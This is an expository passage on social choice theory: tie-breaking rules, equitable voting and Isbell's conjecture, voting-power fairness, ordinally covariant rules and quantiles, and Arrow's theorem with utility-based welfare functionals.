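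The answer changes if subcommittees of the same size must also have the same influence. Bubboloni and Gori then multiply each size by the number of subcommittees that share it. Two subcommittees of three voters can always choose between two alternatives without a tie if one subcommittee may outrank the other, because gcd(3, 3, 2) = 1. If the subcommittees must be interchangeable, they can tie by voting in opposite ways, because gcd(6, 2) = 2.

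Xia keeps the full definitions of anonymity and neutrality but lets a tie-breaker violate them at problematic profiles, where no choice among the tied winners satisfies both. A most equitable tie-breaker satisfies both at every other profile. Xia proves that one exists for any anonymous and neutral rule in the usual settings, including elections by ranked ballot. It is therefore at least as likely as any other tie-breaker to satisfy both properties, whatever the probability of each profile.

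Under the Borda count with two voters and three alternatives, the rankings abc and cba give all three alternatives 2 points, and the tie-breaker must choose b, the fixed point. With abc and bac, only a and b tie, at 3 points each, and this profile is problematic because the fixed point, c, is not in the tie. Six of the 36 profiles are problematic in this way, and a most equitable tie-breaker satisfies anonymity and neutrality at the other 30.

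To break ties consistently, a rule can rename the alternatives to put each profile in a standard form, choose a winner from that form and then reverse the renaming. With ten alternatives, there are more than 3.6 million renamings to compare. For complete rankings, Xia gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the election. To find a standard form, it is enough to compare the renamings that turn a submitted ballot into a fixed ranking, such as 12345 for five alternatives, and there is at most one of these per ballot.

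Feys studies tie-breaking in general, including in sports leagues, chess tournaments and elections. His "anonymity" applies to the things a rule ranks, so for elections it is what we have called neutrality. He proves that no neutral rule can always return a strict ranking if even one possible input has a symmetry that moves an alternative.

Feys describes this as stronger than the earlier impossibility results because it allows no exceptions for particular numbers of voters and alternatives. For elections, however, the symmetrical input he guarantees is one in which nobody votes. If there are always exactly five voters and each must strictly rank three alternatives, no symmetrical profile exists, and Moulin's exception still applies.

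Feys also proposes that a rule should report which alternatives cannot be distinguished using the ballots. With the ballots abc and bac, it would put a and b in one block and c in another. Any strict ranking that keeps the blocks together adds an order within and between them. Feys calls this added order arbitrary, which is right for a and b but too strong for the order between blocks, since both voters rank a and b above c.

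### Equal roles instead of anonymity

Another way to avoid ties is to weaken anonymity for all voters at once and require only that the rule be equitable. A rule is equitable if, for any two voters, some relabelling of the voters puts one in the other's place and never changes the outcome. The earlier rule for nine voters in three districts is an example. From here on there are two alternatives, and the rules are resolute, neutral and monotone. A rule is monotone if an extra vote for an alternative never makes it lose.

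Equitable rules can let a small group decide the outcome. In the district example, four voters out of nine can win. If 81 voters are split into three blocks of 27, and each block is divided in the same way down to single voters, 16 can win. *Equitable voting rules* shows that the smallest winning coalition can be a vanishing share of the electorate as the electorate grows, but can never be smaller than the square root of the number of voters.

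The lower bound follows from the rule's symmetries. Any two winning coalitions must share a voter, since otherwise they could force opposite results. If a winning coalition has c members, moving it by any symmetry of the rule gives a winning coalition, which must therefore overlap the original. Across all the symmetries, each member lands in each of the n places equally often, so the average overlap is c²/n. This average is at least 1, so c is at least √n.

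An equitable rule can also exist for an even number of voters, when anonymity is impossible. Harper (2026), in *Permutation groups, derangements and connections*, constructs one for six voters. We can picture five of them around a table and the sixth in the middle. Any four votes win. If the vote splits three against three, the middle voter's side wins if its other two members sit next to each other. Otherwise, the other side wins.

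The middle voter has no special role. If we number the seats 0 to 4 in order, then swap the middle voter with the voter in seat 0 and the voter in seat 1 with the voter in seat 4, every winning group of three becomes a winning group of three. Rotating the table also preserves the winning groups, so we can combine rotations with these swaps to move any voter into any other's place.

### Isbell's conjecture

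To find which even numbers of voters make this possible, we can apply a version of the fixed-point argument to the voters. Suppose a symmetry of the rule moves every voter, and repeating it 2^k times, for some k, returns them all to their starting places. The voters then form cycles of even length. If they vote yes and no alternately around each cycle, the symmetry swaps the two sides. Symmetry requires the result to stay the same, but neutrality requires it to change, so a neutral rule that never ties cannot have such a symmetry.

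Harper also proves the converse, so an equitable rule for n voters exists exactly when some transitive group of permutations, meaning one that can move any voter to any other's place, contains no permutation of this kind. If n is a power of 2 greater than 1, every transitive group contains one, so there is no equitable rule for 2, 4, 8 or 16 voters.

Any positive integer n can be written as 2ᵃ × b, with b odd. In 1960 the mathematician John Isbell conjectured that, for each b, no equitable rule exists once a is large enough.

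The conjecture was still open in November 2026, according to Harper. Áron Bereczky's results settle the cases b = 1 and b = 3. For b = 3, an equitable rule exists for 6 voters but not for 12, 24, 48 and so on. Pablo Spiga showed that the threshold, if it exists, is at least 3 for b = 7 and at least 4 for b = 15. L. Halpenny proved the corresponding statement for primitive groups, which preserve no division of the voters into blocks like the three districts. Peter Cameron proposed a stronger conjecture as a possible route to a proof. Mathematicians have refuted it for the versions of the problem that replace 2 with a larger prime.

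### Equal voting power

A group may care less about identical roles than about equal influence. Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026), in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, settle the question for two standard measures of a voter's power:

- For the Shapley-Shubik index, put the voters in a random order and add them one at a time to the yes side. A voter's index is the probability that their arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one.
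- For the Banzhaf index, let every other voter choose yes or no by tossing a fair coin. A voter's index is the probability that their own vote then decides the result.

The two measures can differ quite a lot. Suppose voter 1 wins with the support of any one of three other voters, and those three can win without voter 1 only if they all agree. Voter 1 has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/2 and each of the others has 1/6, while the Banzhaf index is 3/4 for voter 1 and 1/4 for each of the others.

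A rule is fair by one of these measures if all voters have the same index. Dhar and colleagues prove that, for n > 1 voters, a Shapley-Shubik-fair rule exists exactly when n is not a power of 2. A Banzhaf-fair rule exists for every n except 2, 4 and 8.

A formula in their paper shows why powers of 2 fail for the Shapley-Shubik index. Let wₖ be the number of winning coalitions of size k that contain a given voter, and let C(n − 1, k − 1) be the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 members from the remaining voters. The voter's index is

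−1 + (2/n) × Σₖ wₖ / C(n − 1, k − 1).

The indices of all n voters add up to 1, so in a fair rule each must be 1/n. Rearranging gives

n + 1 = 2 × Σₖ wₖ / C(n − 1, k − 1).

If n is a power of 2, all the numbers C(n − 1, k − 1) are odd. Multiplying both sides by the product of these numbers gives an odd number on the left and an even number on the right, which is impossible.

Every equitable rule is fair by both indices, but the reverse is not true. For every even n that is not a power of 2, Dhar and colleagues construct a rule in which every voter belongs to the same number of winning coalitions of each size. This makes each index equal across voters, even where no equitable rule exists.

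| Voters | Anonymous | Equitable | Shapley-Shubik-fair | Banzhaf-fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any odd number | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2, 4 or 8 | no | no | no | no |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 12 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 16 | no | no | no | yes |

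## Which rules commute with every order-preserving change of scale?

Numbers on a scale are ordered, so a rule that chooses among them need not treat them all alike. This makes it easy to treat voters equally and never tie. For example, returning the lowest report does both for any number of voters. In this setting, neutrality weakens to ordinal covariance, which requires the rule to commute with every strictly increasing, continuous change of scale.

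Suppose three voters report 1, 4 and 9 on the scale of non-negative numbers. Taking square roots turns the reports into 1, 2 and 3. The table compares three ways of summarising them, including the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product.

| | Result from 1, 4, 9 | Square root of that result | Result from 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 4.67 | 2.16 | 2 |
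| Geometric mean | 3.30 | 1.82 | 1.82 |

The mean fails, as it did in the park example. The geometric mean passes this test but fails when every voter adds 1. The reports become 2, 5 and 10, and their geometric mean is 4.64, whereas adding 1 to the original geometric mean gives 4.30. The median passes both tests, and it would pass with any other increasing function.

Recall that the mean commutes only with affine functions, g(t) = at + b with a > 0. We can adapt Bellini and Liebrich's proof to a group of n voters. Let one voter report x, another report y, and everybody else report the midpoint m = (x + y)/2, so that the mean is m. If the mean commutes with g, then

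g(x) + g(y) + (n − 2)g(m) = n g(m),

which gives g(m) = (g(x) + g(y))/2. Halfway between any two points, the graph of g therefore lies on the straight line that joins them. Halving the gaps again and again puts more and more points on that line, and continuity fills in the rest.

### The outcome is one of the reports

On the whole real line, an ordinally covariant rule never returns a compromise that nobody proposed. The earlier proof for two voters who report 10 and 20 works for any number of voters.

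Suppose the reports are x₁, …, xₙ and the rule returns a number y that nobody reported. If y lies between two neighbouring reports a and b, choose another number y′ between them. Let g(t) = t outside the interval from a to b, and let g rise in a straight line from a to y′ as t goes from a to y, then in a straight line from y′ to b as t goes from y to b. If y lies above the highest report M, let g(t) = t up to M and g(t) = M + 2(t − M) beyond it. If y lies below every report, a mirror image of this last function works.

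In each case g is increasing and continuous, and it leaves every report unchanged but moves y. The rule must therefore still return y, but covariance requires it to return g(y). For example, if the reports are 1, 4 and 9, g can leave all three unchanged and move 5 to 6, so an outcome of 5 would also have to be 6.

A covariant rule must return one of the reports, so it respects unanimity. If everybody reports 7, it returns 7. This also rules out the usual median for an even number of voters, which averages the two middle reports. For the reports 1, 4, 9 and 16, that average is 6.5. Taking square roots turns the reports into 1, 2, 3 and 4, whose median is 2.5, but the square root of 6.5 is about 2.55. A covariant median must return either the lower or the higher of the two middle reports.

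The one exception is that on a scale with endpoints, a covariant rule may return an endpoint nobody has reported. For example, every increasing map of the scale from 0 to 10 onto itself leaves 0 and 10 fixed. Marichal and Mesiar give an example for three voters that we can place on the non-negative numbers. The outcome is 0 if voter 1 reports 0. Otherwise, it is voter 3's report if voter 2 reports 0, and the highest report if not. With reports of 0, 4 and 9 the outcome is 0, but if voter 1 raises the 0 to 0.001, the outcome jumps to 9. To avoid such cases, the scale from here on is the whole real line unless stated otherwise.

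### Rules that pick a voter by the order of the reports

The median, the minimum and the maximum commute with every order-preserving change of scale, but so do many stranger rules. One such rule for three voters returns voter 3's report if voter 1 reports less than voter 2, and voter 1's report otherwise. An increasing function never changes which of two reports is larger, so the rule picks the same voter before and after the change of scale. With reports of 10, 20 and 60, the rule returns 60, but if voter 1 raises their report from 10 to 25, the outcome falls to 25.

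Marichal and Mesiar describe all the covariant rules by sorting profiles into order patterns. A pattern records who reports more than whom and who reports the same number. For any two profiles with the same pattern, some increasing function turns one into the other, so a covariant rule must return the same voter's report throughout the pattern. It can choose a different voter for each pattern.

Three voters' reports can form 13 order patterns. All three reports differ in six patterns, two voters agree and the third differs in another six, and all three agree in the last. A covariant rule has three possible outcomes in each of the first six patterns, two in each of the next six, and one in the last, so there are 3⁶ × 2⁶ = 46,656 covariant rules.

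| Rules on the real line | 2 voters | 3 voters | 4 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariant | 4 | 46,656 | about 7 × 10³⁵ |
| Covariant and anonymous | 2 | 12 | 864 |
| Covariant and continuous | 4 | 18 | 166 |
| Covariant, anonymous and continuous | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Anonymity alone still allows some odd rules. One of the twelve for three voters returns the mode (the most common report), or the lowest report when all three differ. This is plurality rule applied to numbers, with ties broken downwards. It returns 9 when the reports are 4, 9 and 9. If one voter raises a 9 to 10, all the reports differ and the outcome drops to 4.

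### What continuity and anonymity add

A rule is continuous if small changes in the reports never make the outcome jump. Continuity restricts how the chosen voter can change from one order pattern to the next. Suppose voters 1 and 2 have neighbouring reports that cross, while voter 3's stays well above both. If the rule returned voter 3's report before the crossing, it must still do so afterwards, since otherwise the outcome would jump. If it returned voter 1's report, it may switch to voter 2's, because the two are equal when they cross.

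Marichal and Mesiar report that the continuous covariant rules are exactly those we can build from the reports by taking minimums and maximums. Let W be the collection of groups that can always keep the outcome from falling below their own lowest report. Then

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = the maximum, over all groups S in W, of the lowest report in S.

Suppose W consists of the voter sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. The outcome is then the smaller of voter 1's report and the higher of the other two reports, so it never exceeds voter 1's report. If W instead consists of all three pairs and the full set, the outcome is the median. For the reports 1, 4 and 9, the lowest reports in the three pairs are 1, 1 and 4, and the highest of these is 4.

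If the rule is also anonymous, whether a group belongs to W depends only on its size. When the smallest groups in W have s members, the outcome is the s-th highest report. The anonymous, continuous and covariant rules are therefore the order statistics, one for each position from lowest to highest. Requiring that the outcome never fall when a report rises has the same effect as requiring continuity, both here and in the formula above.

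Marichal and Mesiar translate continuity into a condition that applies even to grades such as "fair" or "good". A covariant rule is continuous exactly when, on every finite list of grades, the outcome moves by at most one grade whenever one voter moves their grade by one. The mode fails this condition badly. If three voters award bad, good and good, the mode is good, but if one of them changes good to excellent, the mode drops to bad.

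They also show that a rule is continuous and covariant exactly when it commutes with every continuous function that maps the scale onto itself and never decreases, including functions with flat stretches. A flat stretch gives the same value to numbers that used to differ, so a rule that depends on small differences can fail to commute with it. For example, suppose a rule returns voter 3's report when voter 1 reports less than voter 2. It returns 60 for the reports 10, 20 and 60. A function that sends both 10 and 20 to 10 but leaves 60 alone changes the reports to 10, 10 and 60. The rule now returns 10, but it would have to return 60 to commute with the function.

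### Chambers on quantiles

The economist Christopher Chambers reached similar rules from a question about welfare. In *Ordinal aggregation and quantiles* (2007), he assumes that people's utilities are comparable and asks how to combine them into one number for society on the same scale. The rule must be ordinally covariant, and society's utility must not fall when individual utilities rise. The sum of utilities is not ordinally covariant, but the worst-off person's utility and the median utility both meet the two conditions.

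Chambers represents all such rules as quantiles with respect to a "possibly non-additive set function" on the people involved. With finitely many people, we can define such a function by giving each group in the collection W the value 1 and every other group the value 0. This function need not be additive, meaning that a group's value can differ from the sum of its members' values. An extra condition gives a more familiar kind of quantile, in which each person has a weight and a group belongs to W if its total weight is large enough.

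Not every covariant rule has such weights. Suppose two couples are choosing how much to spend on a holiday. Each person reports an amount, and the rule takes the lower report from each couple and picks the higher of those two. Each couple can then keep the outcome from falling below its own lower report, but a mixed pair, with one member from each couple, can't. If the four people had weights adding up to 1, at least one couple would have a weight of 1/2 or less, so the required weight could be at most 1/2. But if we split the four people into two mixed pairs, at least one pair would have a weight of 1/2 or more, which would be enough to keep the outcome from falling below that pair's lower report, and no mixed pair can do that.

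In *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions* (2009), Chambers considers rules that depend only on the share of voters at each number. Such a rule is anonymous, and its outcome stays the same if we replace every voter with two identical copies. The rule that picks the second-lowest report doesn't meet the second condition, because it gives 4 when the reports are 1, 4 and 9, but 1 when they are 1, 1, 4, 4, 9 and 9.

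Quantiles commute with every order-preserving change of scale. For a share p, the lower p-quantile is the smallest number x such that at least a share p of the voters report x or less. The upper p-quantile has the same definition with "more than" in place of "at least". If half the voters report 4 and half report 9, the lower median is 4 and the upper median is 9.

Chambers proves that a rule is a quantile if it is ordinally covariant, its outcome never falls when the distribution of reports shifts upwards, and it is upper semicontinuous. To see what upper semicontinuity does, suppose slightly more than half the voters report 9 and the rest report 4. The lower and upper medians both stay at 9 as the share reporting 9 shrinks towards one half. At exactly one half the lower median drops to 4, which upper semicontinuity forbids. Bellini and Peri (2021), in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*,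 state both versions of the theorem, with upper semicontinuity giving the upper quantiles and lower semicontinuity the lower ones.

According to Bellini and Peri, Chambers's proof starts with distributions with only two different reports, x and a higher number y, and shows that the outcome must be one of them. We can complete the argument for any finite list of reports by comparison. Covariance makes the choice between x and y depend only on the share of voters who report x, because an increasing function can turn any such pair into any other. As that share grows, the outcome cannot rise, so it changes from y to x at a single cut-off.

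Suppose the cut-off is one half and the reports are 1, 4 and 9. Lowering the 9 to 4 gives 1, 4 and 4, and the outcome is 4 because only a third of the voters report the lower number. Raising the 1 to 4 instead gives 4, 4 and 9, and the outcome is 4 because two-thirds report the lower number. The original reports lie between these two profiles, so their outcome must also be 4.

### Covariance without a monotonicity condition

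Fadina and colleagues replace Chambers's three conditions with the single requirement that the rule commute with every continuous function that never decreases, including functions with flat stretches. They prove that a rule on distributions meets this requirement exactly when it is a lower or an upper quantile.

The flat stretches make a separate monotonicity condition unnecessary. For example, the mode commutes with every strictly increasing function but can fall when a report rises, and a function with a flat stretch rules it out. When the reports are 4, 9 and 10, our version of the mode is 4. Let g leave numbers up to 9 unchanged, map every number from 9 through 10 to 9, and subtract 1 from anything higher. The reports become 4, 9 and 9, so the mode is now 9. Since g(4) is 4, the mode does not commute with g.

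Their proof starts with reports spread evenly between 0 and 1, for which the rule returns some value p. We can turn these reports into any other bounded distribution without gaps by applying that distribution's quantile function, which sends each share to the corresponding quantile. This function is continuous and never decreases, so covariance requires the rule to return the p-quantile of the new distribution. If a distribution has gaps, its quantile function jumps, so Fadina and colleagues instead flatten parts of the scale until the result matches a distribution they have already covered.

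Their condition requires more than commuting with changes of units, however, because it also covers functions with flat stretches, which give different reports the same value. Somebody who thinks the numbers on a scale are arbitrary may still object to this. The condition is easiest to defend when the flat stretch is a practical limit. If an office cannot be heated above 25 degrees, it seems reasonable that capping requests at 25 before the vote should give the same result as capping the outcome. Fadina and colleagues show that strictly increasing functions are enough if the distributions have neither gaps nor clusters of identical reports.

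Fadina and colleagues show that no rule on distributions commutes with every non-decreasing function once functions with jumps are allowed. Suppose the reports are spread continuously and the rule returns r. Let g₁ send every number below r to 0 and every other number to 1. Let g₂ do the same, except that it sends r to 0. The share of voters who report exactly r is zero, so both functions produce the same distribution of zeros and ones, and the rule must return the same outcome for both. But covariance requires that outcome to be g₁(r) = 1 in the first case and g₂(r) = 0 in the second.

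This argument does not apply to a committee with a fixed number of members. Order statistics commute with every function that never decreases, even if it jumps. For example, when the reports are 1, 4 and 9 and r is 4, g₁ maps them to 0, 1 and 1, and g₂ maps them to 0, 0 and 1. The medians of the mapped reports are 1 and 0, as covariance requires.

### Asking for fewer changes of scale

Some results derive quantiles using a much smaller set of functions. In the working paper *Quantiles and Medians*, Chambers shows that increasing concave functions, which never get steeper (the square root is an example), are enough for his theorems.

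Fadina and colleagues require a rule to commute only with functions that add a constant, and with functions that multiply positive numbers by one non-negative factor and negative numbers by another. They also require that small changes in the reports have small effects on the outcome. Combining these functions bends the scale at any point we like, and enough bends approximate any continuous increasing function on a bounded interval. A single bend is enough to exclude the mean. The reports −3 and 3 have a mean of 0, but if we double only the positive numbers, the mean becomes 1.5 while 0 stays at 0.

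The mean commutes with every affine change of scale, so a theorem that assumes only affine covariance needs another condition to exclude it. Chambers and Miller (2023), in *Multiple Adjusted Quantiles*, combine two groups' reports by sorting each group's list from lowest to highest and taking the higher of the two reports at each position. They require the outcome for the combined list to equal the higher of the two groups' outcomes. The mean fails this condition, because the lists (0, 10) and (4, 4) have means of 5 and 4, but the combined list, (4, 10), has a mean of 7. Chambers and Miller prove that only quantiles satisfy this condition, affine covariance and lower semicontinuity together.

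More rules qualify if a rule has to commute only with adding a constant. For example, a policymaker might set the threshold for a tax bracket at the 90th percentile of incomes, or at the 80th percentile plus $5,000 if that is higher. This rule commutes with adding a constant to every income, but not with a change of unit. Suppose the 90th percentile is $100,000 and the 80th is $97,000, so the threshold is $102,000. If we express incomes in cents but still add 5,000, the threshold becomes 10,000,000 cents, or $100,000.

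### Reversing the scale

Some scales have no natural direction. A committee dividing a budget of 100 can vote on how much to spend or how much to save, and the function 100 − t converts one amount into the other. If three members want to spend 10, 20 and 60, choosing the lowest report means spending 10. If they vote on saving instead, their reports are 90, 80 and 40, and choosing the lowest means saving 40 and spending 60. Choosing the median means spending 20 in both cases.

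An order-reversing function turns the k-th lowest report into the k-th highest, so the median is the only order statistic that commutes with such a function. Marichal and Mesiar use this to characterise the median, for an odd number of voters, as the only anonymous, continuous and covariant rule that also commutes with at least one order-reversing function that is its own inverse, such as 100 − t.

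Marichal and Mesiar's condition for passing the test is that whenever the voters are divided into two groups, exactly one of the two groups belongs to W. If the groups in W are the winning coalitions in a vote between a high number and a low one, this means that the vote treats both sides alike and never ties. No anonymous covariant rule passes when the number of voters is even, because the voters can split into equal halves, which is also why majority rule can tie.

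A group of six can avoid the problem by giving up anonymity but keeping equal roles. One such rule uses the winning coalitions from Harper's rule for six voters, five around a table and one in the middle. It chooses the higher of the two middle reports if the three highest reports come from a winning coalition, and the lower otherwise. This rule commutes with both increasing and decreasing changes of scale, so it works as a median for six people.

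For distributions, reversing the scale turns a p-quantile into a (1 − p)-quantile. Fadina and colleagues conclude that the median is the only rule that commutes with all continuous increasing and decreasing functions, if the distributions have no gaps. If half the voters report 4 and half report 9, reversing the scale exchanges the lower and upper medians, so neither commutes with the reversal. They then let the rule return an interval, and the smallest interval that commutes in general runs from the lower median to the upper, here from 4 to 9. They write that, as far as they know, nobody had characterised the median this way before. For an odd number of voters, Marichal and Mesiar's 2009 survey already contained such a result, and Chambers had obtained a generalised median by requiring the result to change sign when every value does.

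### One common scale or a scale for each voter

So far, a change of scale has applied the same function to every voter's report. This makes sense if the voters all use one scale, as they do when they report temperatures. But if the numbers are ratings or utilities, each voter may have a private scale, and then we should be able to apply a different function to each voter's report. It is unclear which function to apply to the outcome in that case, as with the rescaled utilities earlier.

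Marichal and Mesiar answer this question with a principle from measurement theory, due to the psychologist Duncan Luce. A permitted change in the scales of the reports must lead to some permitted change in the scale of the outcome. For ordinal scales, this means that if one profile has a higher outcome than another, it must still have the higher outcome after the change. They call rules that meet this condition comparison meaningful.

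The mean is not comparison meaningful on a common scale. The reports 3 and 5 have a mean of 4, which is less than 4.5, the mean of 1 and 8. An increasing function can leave 1 and 8 unchanged but send 3 to 4 and 5 to 7. The first mean then rises to 5.5 and exceeds the second, which is still 4.5.

Any comparison meaningful rule on a common scale that respects unanimity is also ordinally covariant. Candeal and Induráin (2015) give a short proof in *Comparison meaningful operators and ordinal invariant preferences*. Suppose the outcome of a profile is r. By unanimity, a profile in which everybody reports r also has outcome r. Because the rule is comparison meaningful, the two outcomes must still be equal after we apply an order-preserving change of scale g to all the reports. Everybody in the second profile now reports g(r), so both outcomes are g(r).

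Candeal and Induráin point out that a common ordinal scale lets us compare one person's well-being with another's. If voter 1 is at 3 and voter 2 at 5, voter 2 remains better off after any order-preserving change applied to both scales, although the size of the gap means nothing. If each voter's scale can change separately, we can no longer tell who is better off.

Changing voters' scales separately can reverse a comparison of medians. The reports (1, 4, 9) have a median of 4, and (3, 3, 3) have a median of 3. If we change only voter 2's scale, sending 4 to 2 and 3 to 1.5, the reports become (1, 2, 9) and (3, 1.5, 3), with medians of 2 and 3.

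Marichal and Mesiar show that when the voters have separate scales, the outcome must be either constant or a strictly increasing or decreasing function of a single voter's report. If the rule also respects unanimity, it must return that voter's report. A rule that treats two or more voters alike must be constant.

The argument for two voters is short if we assume that raising a report never lowers the outcome. We compare two profiles, where voter 1 reports more in the second than in the first and voter 2 reports less. Changing each voter's scale separately can turn any such pair of profiles into any other. The outcome must therefore change in the same direction in every such pair, or stay the same in every one.

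Suppose the outcome always stays the same. Then (1, 2) and (1, 1) both have the same outcome as (0, 3), so lowering voter 2's report from 2 to 1 makes no difference. The same reasoning applies to voter 1, so the rule is constant.

Now suppose the outcome always rises, so that voter 1 wins every disagreement. Voter 2 might still matter when voter 1's report stays the same, for example by making the outcome higher at (x, 3) than at (x, 2). Then the intervals between f(x, 2) and f(x, 3) for different numbers x would not overlap, so each would contain a fraction that none of the others contained. This is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions. Voter 2's report therefore has no effect. If the outcome always falls, the same argument applies with the voters exchanged.

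People may also share an underlying scale but draw the lines between grades in different places. Kaplan and Zhao (2025) study this problem in surveys where two groups choose among ordered categories. Suppose the second group's thresholds are never higher than the first group's, so its members reach each category at least as easily. If the first group's answers are nevertheless higher overall, certain quantiles of its underlying distribution must also be higher. Since quantiles commute with increasing functions, this conclusion holds under any order-preserving change to the underlying scale. Kaplan and Zhao contrast it with Bond and Lang's (2019) finding that comparing the underlying means is almost impossible.

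## Do ballots that express intensity escape Arrow's theorem?

Numerical ballots let a group escape Arrow's impossibility theorem only if all voters use a common scale. If each voter has a private scale, the same number may mean different things to different voters.

### Arrow's theorem

Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, states Arrow's theorem about social welfare functions, which turn individual rankings into one for society, with four conditions:

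- Unrestricted domain: the function returns a ranking for every possible profile.
- Pareto: if everybody prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of x and y depends only on how each individual ranks x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no individual whose strict preferences society always adopts.

If there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters, no function satisfies all four conditions. For example, majority voting on each pair fails to return a ranking when three voters submit abc, bca and cab, because it puts a above b, b above c and c above a, each by two votes to one.

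The same three rankings appear in a standard proof. A group is decisive if society ranks any x above any y whenever all the group's members do. The Pareto condition makes the whole electorate decisive. The proof splits a decisive group into two parts, G and H. Everybody in G ranks abc, everybody in H ranks bca and everybody else ranks cab. Both parts prefer b to c, so society ranks b above c. If society also ranks a above c, it sides with G against everybody else on that pair. If it doesn't, c is at least as high as a, so b is above a, and society sides with H against everybody else on a and b.

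Suppose G prevailed on a and c. Now let G rank the alternatives acb, and let everybody else put c first and rank a and b as they like. Society still ranks a above c by independence, and c above b by the Pareto condition, so it ranks a above b however the voters outside G rank that pair. Similar steps cover the other pairs, so G is decisive. We can keep splitting decisive groups this way until one contains a single voter, who is a dictator.

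### The condition that removes intensities

Arrow's independence condition combines two requirements, as d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) point out in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*. The first, binary independence, is that society's ranking of x and y depends only on information about x and y. The second is that the result stays the same when we apply a separate increasing function to each voter's utilities. A rule that meets the second requirement is by definition ordinal, and it cannot use the intensity of voters' preferences.

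A rule can meet either requirement without the other. In the three-voter election, the Borda count gives 5 points to a and 4 to b. If voter 3 changes from bac to bca, a drops to 4 points and ties with b, although every voter still ranks a and b in the same order. So the Borda count is ordinal but violates binary independence. Score voting satisfies binary independence, because the totals for a and b depend only on their own scores, but as we saw, it isn't ordinal.

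Violations of independence happen in practice. In *Judge*, Balinski and Laraki give the example of Florida in the 2000 presidential election, where Al Gore finished 537 votes behind George W. Bush and Ralph Nader received 97,488. They think Gore would clearly have won without Nader in the race.

Another example is the men's European figure skating championship of 1997. Before Vlascenko, the last of the leading skaters, performed, Urmanov was first, Zagorodniuk second and Candeloro third. Vlascenko came sixth, but his performance moved Candeloro above Zagorodniuk. The judges awarded numerical marks, but the rules used them only to work out each judge's ranking, so this was an ordinal rule with a cardinal ballot.

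### Utilities instead of rankings

In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed a framework that can include intensities. A social welfare functional F takes a profile of utility functions u = (u₁, …, uₙ) and returns a ranking of the alternatives. To say how much the numbers mean, we choose a class of transformations and require F to return the same ranking before and after each of them:

F(φ₁∘u₁, …, φₙ∘uₙ) = F(u₁, …, uₙ).

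A larger class makes more profiles equivalent, so the rule can use less information. In the table, every φ is strictly increasing, and b and all the bᵢ are positive.

| Allowed change to voter i's utility | What we can compare | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| φᵢ(uᵢ), separate increasing functions | One person's utility levels | Dictatorship |
| aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ, separate affine functions | One person's gains and losses | Dictatorship |
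| φ(uᵢ), one common increasing function | Different people's levels | Rank dictatorship, leximin |
| aᵢ + buᵢ, affine functions with a common unit | Different people's gains and losses | Sums of utilities |

The entries in the last column assume at least three alternatives, an unrestricted domain, binary independence and a Pareto condition. The last two rows also assume anonymity, and leximin needs two further conditions described below.

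*Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) shows that if a rule satisfies binary independence and the strong Pareto condition, the names of the alternatives cannot matter. Under strong Pareto, society is indifferent between two alternatives if everybody is, and prefers x to y if x is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Suppose society prefers x to y when the voters' utilities are (10, 10, 3) from x and (8, 6, 10) from y, and that two other alternatives, w and z, give the same utilities as x and y respectively. By strong Pareto, society is indifferent between x and w and between y and z, so it must prefer w to z. By independence, it prefers w to z in every profile that gives them these utilities. A rule that satisfies both conditions therefore amounts to a ranking of lists of utilities.

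### Why separate cardinal scales don't help

If a rule's result must stay the same when a separate increasing function is applied to each voter's utilities, the rule can use only the voters' rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies directly. If the result must stay the same only when these functions are affine, the rule can also use ratios of utility differences. For example, if voter 1's utilities for a, b and c are 10, 8 and 0, then moving from c to b gives voter 1 80 per cent of the gain from moving from c to a, and this fraction stays the same under every such affine change. Sen nevertheless proved that dictatorships are the only rules that satisfy Arrow's other conditions.

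The reason is that the fraction involves three alternatives, while binary independence allows the rule to use only two at a time. With just the utilities of a and b, an affine function can turn any gap into any other gap in the same direction. For example, 5t − 40 sends 10 to 10 and 8 to 0, so a slight preference for a over b becomes a strong one. In general, if p > q and p′ > q′, the function

φ(t) = q′ + (p′ − q′)(t − q)/(p − q)

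is affine and increasing, and sends p to p′ and q to q′. We can choose such a function for each voter separately. Society's ranking of a and b can therefore depend only on who prefers which, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

A group can use separate cardinal scales if it gives up binary independence. For example, relative utilitarianism rescales each voter's utilities, as Kim does, so that the best alternative is worth 1 and the worst 0, then adds them up. Changing the origin or unit of one voter's scale doesn't change the result, because the rescaling undoes it. But each alternative's total depends on which others are available, since they may determine the top or bottom of a voter's scale.

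### Comparing levels of well-being

If everybody's utilities are on a common ordinal scale, we can compare people's levels of utility but not the gaps between levels. This gives less information about each individual than a cardinal scale does, but it is enough to avoid dictatorship.

One rule that becomes available ranks alternatives by the utility of the worst-off person, who can differ between alternatives. In the three-voter election, the utilities are (10, 10, 3) from a and (8, 6, 10) from b. The worst-off person is voter 3 under a, with utility 3, and voter 2 under b, with utility 6, so b is better. Applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities preserves this comparison.

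A rank dictatorship is a rule that always follows whoever is in a particular position, such as the worst-off, the second worst-off or the median. Roberts credits Louis Gevers with the result that anonymous rules must take this form if only utility levels can be compared. This is related to the order statistics in the previous section. Suppose each list of utilities is exactly as good as some list in which everybody has the same utility, r. Then r is an ordinally covariant function of the original list, by the argument that Candeal and Induráin used for comparison meaningful rules. Since r also never falls when utilities rise and treats everybody alike, it must be an order statistic.

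Rank dictatorships do not register some clear improvements. For example, a rule that compares only the worst-off ranks (3, 10, 10) no higher than (3, 4, 4). Leximin corrects this by comparing the worst-off first, then the second worst-off if the worst-off are equal, and so on. It satisfies the strong Pareto condition but is not continuous. It ranks (3, 10) above (3, 4), but lowering the 3 in the first list by any amount, however small, reverses the ranking.

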